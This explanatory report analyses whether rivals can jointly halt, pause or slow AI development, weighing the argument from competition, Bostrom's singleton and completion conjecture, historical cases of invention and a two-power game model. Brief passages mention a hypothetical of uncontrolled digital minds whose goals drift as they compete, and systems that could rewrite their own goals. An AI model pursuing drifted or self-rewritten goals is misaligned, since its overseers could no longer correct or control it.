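# Can global governance halt technological progress, and is AI progress inevitable without it?

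## The argument from competition and the reply to it

The argument from competition holds that rivals will not jointly give up developing a powerful technology unless an authority over all of them makes them do so, because the technology would give its holders an advantage over everyone else. Few people expect such an authority, so many conclude that development will continue. The argument applies to any technology that confers power, but it is now often made about artificial intelligence (AI). Critics reply that the conclusion rests on doubt about world government, and that this doubt leads people to treat development as inevitable when it depends on choices.

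In the AI debate, people usually use the argument to explain why those who want to slow AI down do not. Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, raised this question after reporting that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast and that many politicians and AI developers also want to slow down. Those developers include Amodei (2026), the head of the leading AI company Anthropic, whose *We Must Pace the Frontier* called in September for slower improvement in the capabilities of AI models. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably.

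Days after AI CEOs called for a slowdown, President Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). The Speaker of the US House, Mike Johnson, said that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium (Reuters, cited in Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties.

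### Halting, pausing and slowing

"AI cannot be stopped" is ambiguous because people use "stop" to mean several things. Halting a technology means stopping its development with no end date. Pausing it means stopping for a set time, or until developers meet some condition. Slowing it means letting development continue more slowly. Forgoing it means leaving it undeveloped even though one could develop it and would gain from it.

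Each of these was proposed or carried out in 2026. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every field) permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). That would be a halt, though only for one class of systems. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks when it found that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking. Amodei's proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build their own successors, would be a slowdown. Rodriguez describes both a pause and a slowdown. The pause is a system of checkpoints, under which a company whose model reaches a dangerous level of capability must stop making it more powerful until it can show that it can keep the model under control. The slowdown is a ceiling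 on computing power that rises slowly over the years, so no company has to stop.

Writers do not always distinguish slowing from pausing or halting. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay that much of the later debate resembles, uses "slowing down" to mean a general fall in speed, a shift of effort away from risky work, or a stop to whole categories of research until researchers are highly confident that the research is safe. This report calls the last of these a pause, and it could become a halt if that confidence never came.

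The distinction matters because a reason against halting may have no force against slowing. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. They keep up partly by learning from the leaders' models and methods, so they would have less to learn from if the leaders slowed. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down by itself and probably keep a lead, though limits on computing power or automated research would remove a good part of it. These are estimates about a contest that changes quickly, and they do not apply to a halt. A lead of some months cannot survive an indefinite stop by one side, so the argument from competition is strongest when applied to halts.

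### Four premises

People rarely write the argument out. Its parts are these:

- **P1.** Whoever develops a powerful technology gains an advantage over those who do not.
- **P2.** Rivals will therefore not forgo it together unless something enforces the agreement.
- **P3.** Only global governance close to a world government could enforce it.
- **P4.** No such government will exist in time.
- **Conclusion.** Development will continue.

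P1 has long historical precedent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom observed in his handbook chapter *The Future of Humanity* that when a country adopted policies that stopped its growth, other countries kept developing until they were strong enough to invade it or force it to reform. Companies face this penalty sooner. Rodriguez points out that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release something better and win over customers, investors and researchers.

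The same argument supports P2. Each company may believe that a general slowdown would be safer for everyone, yet none wants to slow down first. As an example of the result, Rodriguez cites OpenAI, which in 2025 revised its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

P3 applies the same problem to states. A national government can bind the companies on its territory, but no higher authority can bind the governments, and a promise between them does little if a strong state can break it in secret or withdraw. P4 is a political forecast, in which "in time" means before someone develops the technology, since a world government founded afterwards would be too late to prevent it.

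The argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. Here *J* stands for "rivals jointly forgo the technology", *E* for "something enforces their agreement" and *W* for "governance close to a world government exists in time". P2 is "if *J*, then *E*", P3 is "if *E*, then *W*" and P4 is "not *W*". P3 and P4 together imply that nothing enforces the agreement. Combined with P2, this implies that rivals do not jointly forgo the technology. At least one of them goes ahead, so development continues. P1 is used only as the reason for believing P2.

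P1 to P3 alone imply only "if *J*, then *W*", meaning that development will continue unless something close to a world government arises in time. Someone who accepts that could take it as a reason to build such an institution. P4, a purely political claim, removes the "unless" and allows people to call development inevitable. Even then, "inevitable" overstates the result, because predicting what people will do doesn't prove that they could not do otherwise.

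The argument's validity also doesn't settle how confident anyone should be in its conclusion. Suppose someone gives P2 a probability of 80 percent, P3 80 percent if P2 is true, and P4 80 percent if both are true. The probability that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. The conclusion is at least that likely, and could be more likely because development might continue for other reasons, but 51 percent is far from certainty.

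### Global governance, world government and the singleton

The argument depends heavily on what "close to a world government" means in P3. Global governance, the broadest term used here, covers any rules and institutions that bind actors across the world, from a treaty on a single weapon to a world state. A world government is its strongest form, a single political authority that can enforce its laws on all states.

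Bostrom introduced a third term, "singleton", which overlaps with both. *What is a Singleton?* (2006) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and could control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship would qualify, but Bostrom treats world government as only one type of singleton among many. A superintelligent machine that nobody could challenge would also be a singleton, though not a government in the ordinary sense. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within its reach.

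Two of Bostrom's examples have no central governing body. In one, all sufficiently advanced cultures come to hold the same basic values, and Bostrom counts the values together with the people who hold them as an "agency" in a broad sense. In the other, a moral code spreads because its followers favor each other. Once enough people follow it and can check on one another well enough, outsiders gain by joining, and the code may become universal without anyone imposing it.

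Bostrom writes that all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems, and he lists dangerous arms races first among those problems. This gives some support to the idea behind P3. But his definition also shows that a singleton would have much more power than P3 requires. To enforce a ban on one technology, an institution must be able to detect forbidden work and stop it, even inside the most powerful states. It has no obvious need to levy taxes or draw borders. Many possible institutions would be stronger than today's treaties but weaker than a world government, and P3 is true only if none of them would be enough to enforce a ban.

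### Bostrom on how progress might end

*The Future of Humanity* (2009), a longer paper by Bostrom with the same title as the handbook chapter, is an early discussion of the same problem. Bostrom sorts humanity's possible futures into extinction, repeated collapse, a plateau, and a "posthuman" condition in which technology has radically changed human life. The plateau is the relevant case here. Technological capability rises somewhat further and then levels off for good, and Bostrom asks what could cause that.

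He finds two explanations implausible: that physical law forbids further development, and that the work is simply too hard. Then he turns to choice. Humanity might "decide" to stop, he writes, with the verb in quotation marks because nobody need take the decision as such. "Systems, institutions, or attitudes" could emerge that block development, by design or as a side effect. He sets out four difficulties for anyone who expects this:

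1. Enough unwillingness would have to arise to overcome what now looks like an inexorable process of innovation.
2. The decision would have to take effect everywhere, so that no country and no underground movement could carry on the research.
3. The policy would have to survive for tens of thousands of years and beyond.
4. The cause of all this must not itself transform the human condition, as worldwide mind control or a very intensive system of surveillance might.

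The second difficulty is close to P2 and P3, but Bostrom does not say that only a world government could overcome it. He does not mention world government in the passage, and his list includes attitudes as well as institutions. Later in the paper he describes a political route to complete stasis, in which a "very stable political system" with greatly increased powers of surveillance and population control chooses to preserve the status quo, but he offers this only as an example. So the paper leaves open the possibility, which P3 excludes, that progress could stop without a single government, although Bostrom clearly thinks any permanent stop unlikely.

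He was also asking a harder question than the one about AI. He asked what could hold all technology below a certain level for good, which he says would require global and permanent relinquishment. A halt to one technology must also be global, if P1 is right about it, but people could end it whenever they chose, and research in other fields could continue. A pause would require even less. Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture", that all important capabilities will eventually arrive, likewise applies only if development efforts do not effectively cease.

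### The reply

The reply to the argument is that P3 and P4 may be false, and that doubt about world government may keep people from asking whether they are true.

Grace objects to P3 that people picture coordination too narrowly, as one explicit agreement among all parties that every party has a standing incentive to break. She points to other ways that large numbers of people come to act alike. Several countries with similar interests may pass similar laws without a central body to arrange it. Stigma may keep people away from a line of research even when they do not share the moral view behind the stigma. One of her examples is human cloning, which hardly anyone pursues in any country, although as far as she knows no explicit agreement between countries is responsible.

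Some of Grace's cases challenge the earlier premises instead. If advanced AI is likely enough to kill the people who build it, then building it confers no advantage and P1 fails. Grace compares this to eating sand, which nobody needs a treaty to avoid. If the risk is moderate, P2 is in doubt. Grace constructs a simple game in which building carries an even chance of destroying everyone. Each player does best to copy the other, so if both hold back, neither has a reason to start. But players act on the risk they perceive, so a government that thinks the danger is small will behave as if it were in an ordinary race, whatever the actual risk.

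Grace's later post, *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), questions whether coordination would be so difficult in practice. Altman, Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis all say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk, and all four lead companies competing to develop it. Grace asks whether, if they agreed to a mutual pause, they really couldn't persuade the others whose consent they need and work out how to enforce it. She acknowledges that one of those others is the leader of China, but asks what exactly the problem is there. Her questions shift the burden of proof to those who say coordination is too hard, but don't settle whether it is.

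Some evidence on China comes from a forum in Hong Kong that followed a second essay by Amodei in November. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* quotes Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, as saying that "development is paramount". Yet Gao also said that restrictions should target systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, which is close to Amodei's own concern. The panellists saw room for cooperation through the dialogue on AI risks and the incident notification mechanism that the two countries announced in September. Neither comes close to enforcement, and their current status is unclear.

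P4 is harder to attack than P3. Bostrom thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually. He cites the long trend from bands to states to international bodies, and notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars, so another catastrophe might speed up the process. But P4 is about whether a singleton will form in time, and showing that one will probably form eventually doesn't refute that, especially when the technology may arrive within years. If P3 is false, though, the conclusion doesn't follow even if P4 is true.

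The other part of the reply is about how people reason. Grace wrote in 2022 that people who feared extinction from AI had spent about fifteen years on the extraordinarily ambitious project of designing a safe superintelligence, yet dismissed slowing AI as too ambitious to discuss. She suspected a habit of treating any force above zero as unlimited, so that a stop that cannot last forever counts as no stop at all, and a rule that misses one dangerous project counts as worthless. Someone with that habit will go from "there will be no world government" to "nothing can be done" without considering the options in between. Grace says she was describing her own corner of a large community. Even if her diagnosis is accurate, it does not show that P3 is false, because people can hold a true belief for a poor reason.

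People can reject the idea that AI progress is inevitable without supporting a slowdown. Karpf writes that nothing about the AI future is inevitable, and he wants regulation that the industry does not write for itself. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, told the Hong Kong forum that AI is an engineering system built by humans, not an uncontrollable natural force, and that evidence and market forces should set its pace.

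Amodei (2026) takes a more mixed position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he rejects the idea that AI development carries a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and societies choose. Yet in the same essay, as quoted by Common Dreams, he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and safe development is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was not possible. Only the first reason concerns competition. The other two are reasons not to want a stop, and someone who does not want one has little reason to find out whether it is feasible.

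## What it means to call technological progress inevitable

The argument from competition concludes that development will continue. In public debate this often becomes the claim that AI is inevitable, which can mean any of four things:

- AI of a certain kind will exist some day.
- It will exist soon.
- It will take a particular form, such as machines that replace workers instead of tools that help them.
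- Nobody's choices make any difference to whether it arrives, when, or in what form.

The claim about choices is that something is unconditionally inevitable, meaning it will happen whatever anyone does. The claims about existence, date and form can be conditional, meaning they may be true only because people will make certain choices.

Nuclear weapons illustrate the difference between a technology being inevitable eventually and being inevitable by a particular date. Even if they were bound to exist some day, because physicists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and several governments could exploit it, it does not follow that they had to exist by 1945. In The Guardian's *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025), the journalist Garrison Lovely calls the bomb of 1945 a highly contingent outcome, because the Americans built it in the mistaken belief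 that Germany was ahead of them. He quotes the historian Philip Zelikow, who finds it unclear "when or possibly even if" anyone would have built an atomic bomb had the United States not done so during the war. It is plausible that the date was uncertain, but hard to accept that the bomb might never have been built, since Britain and the Soviet Union also had reasons to want it.

The design and number of nuclear weapons weren't fixed either. The American project built one type of bomb with uranium and another with plutonium, and states have since cut the world's warheads to below 20 percent of their 1986 peak. So someone can believe that nuclear weapons were certain to exist eventually and still think that governments' choices decided their date, design and number.

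### Technological determinism

Technological determinism is a family of views on which technology develops largely by its own logic and then shapes the societies that use it. The extreme version rules out human choice, while milder versions hold only that both tendencies are strong. Social constructivists instead explain technologies by the interests and decisions of the people who make, sell and buy them.

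Constructivists and determinists can both be right, at different scales. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* uses the example of the household refrigerator, which runs on an electric motor instead of burning natural gas because the electric power industry influenced consumers decades ago, not because electricity was bound to prevail. Over twenty years in one country, companies and their marketing can therefore explain which kind of refrigerator people have, as constructivists argue. Over centuries, industrial countries probably all end up with some way of keeping food cold, which fits the determinist view.

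Determinism is therefore most plausible for broad capabilities, long periods and large groups of societies. It also requires some pressure that pushes those societies in the same direction. One candidate is economic and military competition, which puts societies that don't adopt effective technologies at a disadvantage. Constructivism is more plausible for particular designs and short periods. Much of the dispute about AI concerns the next few years and the conduct of a few companies, so even a determinist about the long run should expect choices to matter there.

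Bostrom regards technological capability as a key determinant of the ground rules of human civilisation, but he says one can believe this without accepting any strong form of determinism. He suggests that if history ran again, the Industrial Revolution might come at a very different time and place, or there might be only a slow and steady trickle of invention instead.

### The technological completion conjecture

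Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is a precise version of the claim that technologies will exist some day. He conjectures that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". By "possible" he means consistent with physical laws and material constraints. A looser version on the EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* page covers every capability that physics allows. That version is easier to doubt, because people may never bother to develop a pointless capability.

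The reasoning behind the conjecture is that neglecting a line of research only delays the capability it would lead to. If nobody funds the research, people may still reach the capability by an indirect route, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

Bostrom leaves open whether development efforts will cease, and he points out that someone could accept the conjecture and still expect research to stop before it is complete. But the condition concerns science and technology in general, so a halt to AI research alone would not count. If advanced AI is possible and counts as an important basic capability, the conjecture implies that people will eventually obtain it unless development efforts in general effectively cease.

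Using the conjecture as an argument against a permanent ban on AI would be circular. Bostrom names two ways in which the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be possible in principle but so difficult that even endless effort would not reach it. Or some capability might depend on a technology that people could develop but never do, although research continues elsewhere. Supporters of a permanent ban on superintelligence hope to bring about the second possibility, so citing the conjecture against them assumes that they will fail. Evidence that such exceptions do not occur would count against them.

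The conjecture also doesn't specify when people will obtain a capability. It would be true whether that happened in 2030 or ten thousand years later, so a pause of any length is compatible with it. Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability does not mean that people will use it in a particular way, or at all.

### Evidence from the history of invention

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) use historical evidence to argue for a bolder view: humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and way, whatever it chooses now. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They compare civilisation to a stream running into a valley, where barriers "will only delay the inevitable". On their view, AI that can entirely replace human workers is certain to come, because it will be far more useful than tools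 that assist them.

Barnett and colleagues make claims about what will exist and what form it will take. They accept that choices make some difference, because barriers can cause delay.

Their first body of evidence is simultaneous discovery. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the modern process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany developed jet engines independently in the late 1930s. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice describing an almost identical design. Barnett and colleagues quote the sociologist of science Robert K. Merton, who thought that independent multiple discovery was in principle "the dominant pattern" and that discoveries made only once were the ones that required special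 explanation. They infer that an invention follows quickly once its prerequisites exist.

These cases show that no single inventor was indispensable, since the world would still have had Gray's telephone without Bell. They also show that several people were trying at once, but not that they had to try. Suppose that ten teams work independently on an invention and that each has a 10 percent chance of success in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. If one team gives up, the chance falls only to 61 percent, but if all ten give up, it falls to zero. Simultaneous discovery therefore supports the competition argument's claim that restraint by a single developer achieves little, but it is not evidence about joint restraint.

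Another problem is that the sample contains only things that somebody invented. If a device was possible for centuries but nobody tried to build it, there is no patent dispute over it to include.

Two estimates suggest that hardware alone does not determine when an AI model appears. Barnett and colleagues estimate from chip company Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. Lovely writes in The Guardian that the computing power for GPT-2, an earlier and much weaker model, existed more than a decade before OpenAI trained it, but people did not know whether training such a model was worthwhile. A likely reason for the shorter delay with GPT-4 is that by 2022 developers had come to believe that larger models would repay their cost.

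The second set of evidence comes from societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached the Americas in 1519, the Aztec and Spanish civilisations had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated agriculture, cities with rectangular street grids, currency, monumental stone buildings and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution. They compare this to biology, where vertebrates and cephalopods (the group that includes squid and octopuses) separately evolved very similar eyes.

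This is good evidence that societies converge on broad capabilities over very long periods, but much weaker evidence about when a technology will appear or what form it will take. Writing appeared in Mesopotamia more than two thousand years before it appeared in Mesoamerica, and Barnett and colleagues note that one region wrote on clay and the other on bark paper. The Spanish also had steel, guns and ocean-going ships, which the Aztecs lacked. A gap of two thousand years matters a great deal to anyone deciding what to do about AI, even if it hardly matters to the question of whether a technology will ever exist. There is also no sign that either society tried to prevent irrigation or stone building, so the comparison does not test whether people can forgo a technology they have reason to fear.

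### Accumulation and the cost of the next step

Another argument is that inventions build on each other. Nobody could invent the telescope before people learned to grind lenses. Barnett and colleagues call these dependencies a "tech tree", which people discover rather than design. Bostrom observes that useful knowledge also tends to accumulate, so each generation starts from a more advanced point than the last. A technology that requires an enormous project today may later require only a small one, which many more people could attempt.

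This argument is more troubling for supporters of a permanent halt than the other two, because it suggests that a ban would become harder to keep over time. Still, prerequisites only make the next step possible. Somebody has to decide to take it, and for the most capable AI systems that step is now extremely expensive. Meta, the owner of Facebook, expects capital expenditures of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, driven largely by AI infrastructure, according to *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Meta's managers had to decide to spend this money, and they have raised the bottom of the range in every quarterly report since January, when it was $115 billion.

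Spending on this scale is also hard to hide. Lovely notes in The Guardian that advanced general models need enormous arrays of supercomputers, with chips from a highly monopolistic industry. He suggests that governments could set rules that affect only developers able to spend more than $100 million on a single training run. This answers the claim, which he attributes to a technology entrepreneur, that regulators would have to control every line of code anyone writes. It answers the argument from accumulation less completely, because if the cost of reaching a given level of capability keeps falling, developers will eventually reach it for less than $100 million, and a fixed threshold will no longer cover them.

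Effective accelerationism ("e/acc"), a Silicon Valley ideology, appeals to physics instead of history. Its followers claim that the second law of thermodynamics makes artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, inevitable. They call the force driving it "technocapital" and, in the manifesto that Lovely quotes, describe it as an engine that nobody can stop. But the second law states that the entropy of an isolated system, roughly its disorder, does not decrease. This holds whether a planet is lifeless or covered in data centres, so the law cannot be used to predict which machines people will build.

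Altman told the *New York Times* in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible", deliberately paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer. His remark leaves a similar gap, because possibility is necessary but many technologies also need a buyer, a budget and a reason to build them.

### How Barnett and colleagues treat exceptions

If technology follows a fixed course, cases where people gave up a useful technology need explaining. Barnett and colleagues discuss two. They argue that the United States nearly ended nuclear power because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectricity could do the same work almost as cheaply. They say human cloning looks like a genuine counterexample, but that it would take many decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a meaningful competitive advantage. Only about one generation has passed since cloning became feasible, so they think its absence so far proves little.

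They regard nuclear weapons as a fairer test because these have no substitute. Many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. They also cite three failed attempts at control. Catholic monarchies censored the printing press in the 15th and 16th centuries but could not contain Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within five years. They conclude that prevention fails when a technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages" to those who adopt it.

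They began by claiming that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies regardless of its choices, but that conclusion covers only technologies that bring a large and rapid advantage. This much narrower claim is close to P1 and P2 of the argument from competition, so the essay's case for inevitability depends on rivalry, although it seemed to offer independent grounds.

AI may well fit their description, since it could raise productivity in almost every kind of work and would bring those gains much sooner than cloning would. But the rule needs a way to measure the advantage in advance. If people can explain every successful restriction afterwards by saying the advantage was too small or too slow, no case could count against the rule.

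The failed controls also differ from a halt. Printing presses, industrial machines and encryption software already existed when governments tried to restrict them, and each government or group of governments had rivals outside its reach. These examples show how hard it is to stop an existing technology from spreading, but not what would happen if everyone able to develop a new technology agreed not to. Nuclear weapons are a better comparison because one country after another developed them, although Lovely replies that governments abandoned most of the roughly three dozen programmes they started.

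### Why date and order matter

Even if AGI is certain to arrive, people have reasons to care when it does. Lovely grants that nobody can rule out AGI over many millennia, but he says it matters whether people build it in five, 20 or 100 years. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for a 2025 report that predicted dire outcomes from AI, holds that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down. The group wants to delay it until 2040 so that the world is ready.

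Barnett and colleagues care about the date for the opposite reason. They expect full automation to produce medical cures that could greatly extend billions of lives, so they consider every year of delay harmful. Lovely asks why anyone who thinks AGI is inevitable would bother to convince other people. Barnett and colleagues' essay suggests that they want to recruit people who can bring the date forward. It ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs and "help accelerate the inevitable", which makes sense only if the engineers' choices can change the date.

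Choices can also change the order in which technologies arrive. Drago (2025), replying to Mechanize in *Technocalvinism*, rejects total technological determinism and defends "differential" development. This means advancing some technologies ahead of others, such as a defence against a dangerous technology before the technology itself. Even someone who accepts the completion conjecture can support this policy. Bostrom allows that research funding can bring some capabilities sooner, and says the results of obtaining them all may depend on their order, on the surrounding laws and cultures, and on chance.

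Other critics of Mechanize accept more of its determinism. *human agency at stake* agrees that automation is inevitable but denies that this inevitability curtails human agency. *Water Above the Ocean* also accepts a kind of technological determinism, but doubts that full automation would be good for most people. If governments no longer depended on their citizens' labour, it argues, citizens would have to rely on their rulers' kindness or on the power of a population that does no economically valuable work. Someone can therefore accept that the technology will arrive and still dispute how it will affect people's lives.

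Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that people use the term "artificial intelligence" as if it referred to a coherent set of existing or near-future technologies, when it does not. If she is right, "AI is inevitable" has no definite meaning until the speaker names a capability. "Some system will automate AI research by 2030" is a clear prediction, but it is also easier to test and dispute, and evidence that people will build one kind of system may tell us little about another.

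### Who rejects inevitability

People who say AI is not inevitable often mean different things. Lovely makes the broadest claim, that no technology is inevitable, "not even something as tempting as AGI". An essay from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, says AI is already widely used and disputes only that its consequences are inevitable, because its meaning will come from the uses that humans design.

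Emrys Schoemaker, who directs a digital governance lab at the Graduate Institute in Geneva, objects to the forecast that today's leading AI companies will stay ahead permanently. He uses the phrase "politics of inevitability" for treating one contestable forecast as settled and then asking governments to act on it. A government that accepts this forecast will think it can only choose between American and Chinese patrons. If it instead expects cheaper open models (those that developers release for others to run and adapt) to remain good enough to build on, it may see a third option, pooling money and computing power with its neighbours. Schoemaker concedes that this is neither easy nor assured, and that the $60 billion Africa AI Fund remains "far more announced than disbursed".

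Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, rejected inevitability in a post on the social network X on 22 November 2026. He was responding to a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, which Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge had produced with the company's AI model Claude. Other mathematicians had not yet checked the proof. Wang wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that AI models were clearly going to be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research. In the same post, which Lichtenberg quotes, he complained of "a particular form of lazy thinking within the AI industry", the view that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is how to build it safely. The next day he added that "this path is not inevitable" and that leadership matters more than ever, in a post that ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr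 Wang* (2026) reproduces.

It is not obvious which claim Wang rejects, but he probably means that superintelligence need not take the form of a "handover" of society to AI, and that the choices of people like him affect the outcome. As examples of such choices, he cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse model for months, and a call by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, for AI companies to devote the vast majority of their computing power to serving people and customers rather than to recursive self-improvement. Wang can hardly mean that superintelligence will never exist or is far away, since he announces that it is arriving.

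According to Common Dreams, Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, agreed with the main point of the post but noticed that Wang did not say Meta would slow down or stop, or that the government should make it do so. Fithian proposed immediately stopping the training of new frontier models and negotiating an agreement with China. The delay to Muse shows that a company can choose to release a model later, but it is weak evidence that a company will give up developing one.

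Wang believes a good future is possible but that it "likely involves the whole industry taking meaningfully different actions", according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He did not say how the industry would come to do this.

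## Why competitors find it hard to forgo a technology

Wang wants the whole industry to act differently. According to P2, rivals will not do that unless something enforces their agreement, because each has too much to gain from breaking it.

Competition could make a technology hard to forgo in two ways. Over centuries, groups that adopt a useful technology may outgrow or defeat groups that do not, even if nobody plans or foresees it. Over months or years, governments and companies may develop a technology because they expect to fall behind without it. This faster process depends on what people believe about the technology, including how dangerous they think it is.

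### How a useful technology spreads

Assadi illustrates the slow process with the rise of farming in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Farmers could get more food from a given area of land than hunter-gatherers, so their societies grew larger. When the two fought over land, the farmers tended to win. Hunter-gatherers had to migrate, die or take up farming themselves, and after thousands of years nearly everyone lived by farming.

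Most people would probably not have chosen farming, since early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. The writer Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi answers that it was not really a mistake, because no one chose it for humanity. He presents his account as a plausible reading of the evidence, not settled history.

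The advantage can be small if the process runs long enough. Suppose two populations start at the same size and one grows 0.1 percent a year faster. After 1,000 years, the faster-growing population is about 2.7 times as large as the other, and after 5,000 years it is about 148 times as large.

Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. He excludes compromises that leave everyone partly dissatisfied, and competition that people set up on purpose, such as elections. In one of his hypothetical examples, digital minds that are easy to copy and modify compete for work without any control. The hardest-working versions might multiply and displace the others, and their goals might drift far from anything people wanted at the start. An evolutionary future is not necessarily bad, since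 the definition concerns only whether anyone chose it.

Farming is good evidence for P1 but weak evidence for P2. Nobody in the Stone Age could negotiate a worldwide agreement to forgo farming, so the case doesn't show whether competition would have broken one. Assadi accepts that this arguably limits what we can infer about the future from the past. He thinks that a world government, strong multilateral coordination or a strong advantage for defenders could each, in principle, stop competitive pressure.

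That pressure also seems weaker now than it was for early farmers. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and looser rules could make those countries more competitive. Assadi, citing the political scientist Allan Dafoe, grants that choice and imitation appear to shape the modern world more than selection does.

He gives two reasons why this may not last. Wealth per person cannot grow forever on limited resources, so people may one day live close to subsistence again, with little to spare for anything that does not help them compete. Competition also has too little time now to weed out practices that are inefficient at one level of technology before the next level arrives, but it would have enough if technological change slowed down.

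Both reasons concern a distant future in which growth or technological change has slowed, so they do not explain why a company should find it hard to forgo developing an AI system in 2026, when the technology is changing very fast. That difficulty would have to come from companies foreseeing an advantage, and people do not always see an advantage or act on it. In an example Grace gives, Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to develop penicillin as a drug until 1939, even though about 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illnesses.

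AI companies, by contrast, already know what they could gain, and they watch each other closely. Rodriguez also expects the disadvantage of holding back to grow. If OpenAI pauses for a month today, its competitors get about a month ahead. If a competitor had AI that could do all AI research, thousands of copies could work around the clock, and the same pause might put OpenAI several months behind. She acknowledges that nobody knows what would happen if AI took over all AI research. If she is right, P1 will become more true of AI as the technology improves, and a company that intends to pause will lose less ground by doing so early.

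### A worked example with two powers

Whether foresight leads rivals to develop a technology depends on what they expect to happen if they do. Suppose two powers must each decide whether to develop a technology. If neither does, each gets 0. If only one does, the developer gains 10 and its rival loses 10. If both do, neither gains an advantage. Development may also cause a catastrophe in which each power loses 100, even if only one developed the technology. The probability of catastrophe is *q* if one power develops it and *p* if both do.

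A power that develops alone can therefore expect 10 − 100*q*, and the rival that held back can expect −10 − 100*q*. If both develop, each can expect −100*p*. The outcome depends on the two probabilities:

| *q* | *p* | Developing alone | Forgoing while the rival develops | Both developing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 5 | −15 | −8 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.15 | 0.24 | −5 | −25 | −24 | Stag hunt |
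| 0.15 | 0.30 | −5 | −25 | −30 | Forgoing is always best |

With *q* at 0.05 and *p* at 0.08, each power does best by developing the technology, whatever its rival does. If the rival forgoes it, developing brings a gain of 5 instead of 0. If the rival develops it, developing brings a loss of 8 instead of 15. Both powers therefore develop it and can each expect to lose 8, although each would have lost nothing if both had forgone it. This is the situation P2 describes, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to forgo the technology would not help, because each power would gain by breaking it.

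With *q* at 0.15 and *p* at 0.24, the technology is dangerous enough that developing it alone brings a loss of 5, so each power prefers to forgo it if the other does. But a power that expects its rival to develop it will do so too, since losing 24 is slightly better than losing 25. This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. Here an agreement could last without an enforcer if each power trusted the other to keep it.

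If *p* rises to 0.30 and *q* stays at 0.15, a power does best to forgo the technology whether or not its rival is developing it.

The difference between 0.24 and 0.30 has a natural interpretation. If each project had an independent 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.85², or about 28 percent. The figure would be lower if both projects had the same faults and tended to fail in the same circumstances, and higher if racing made both powers careless.

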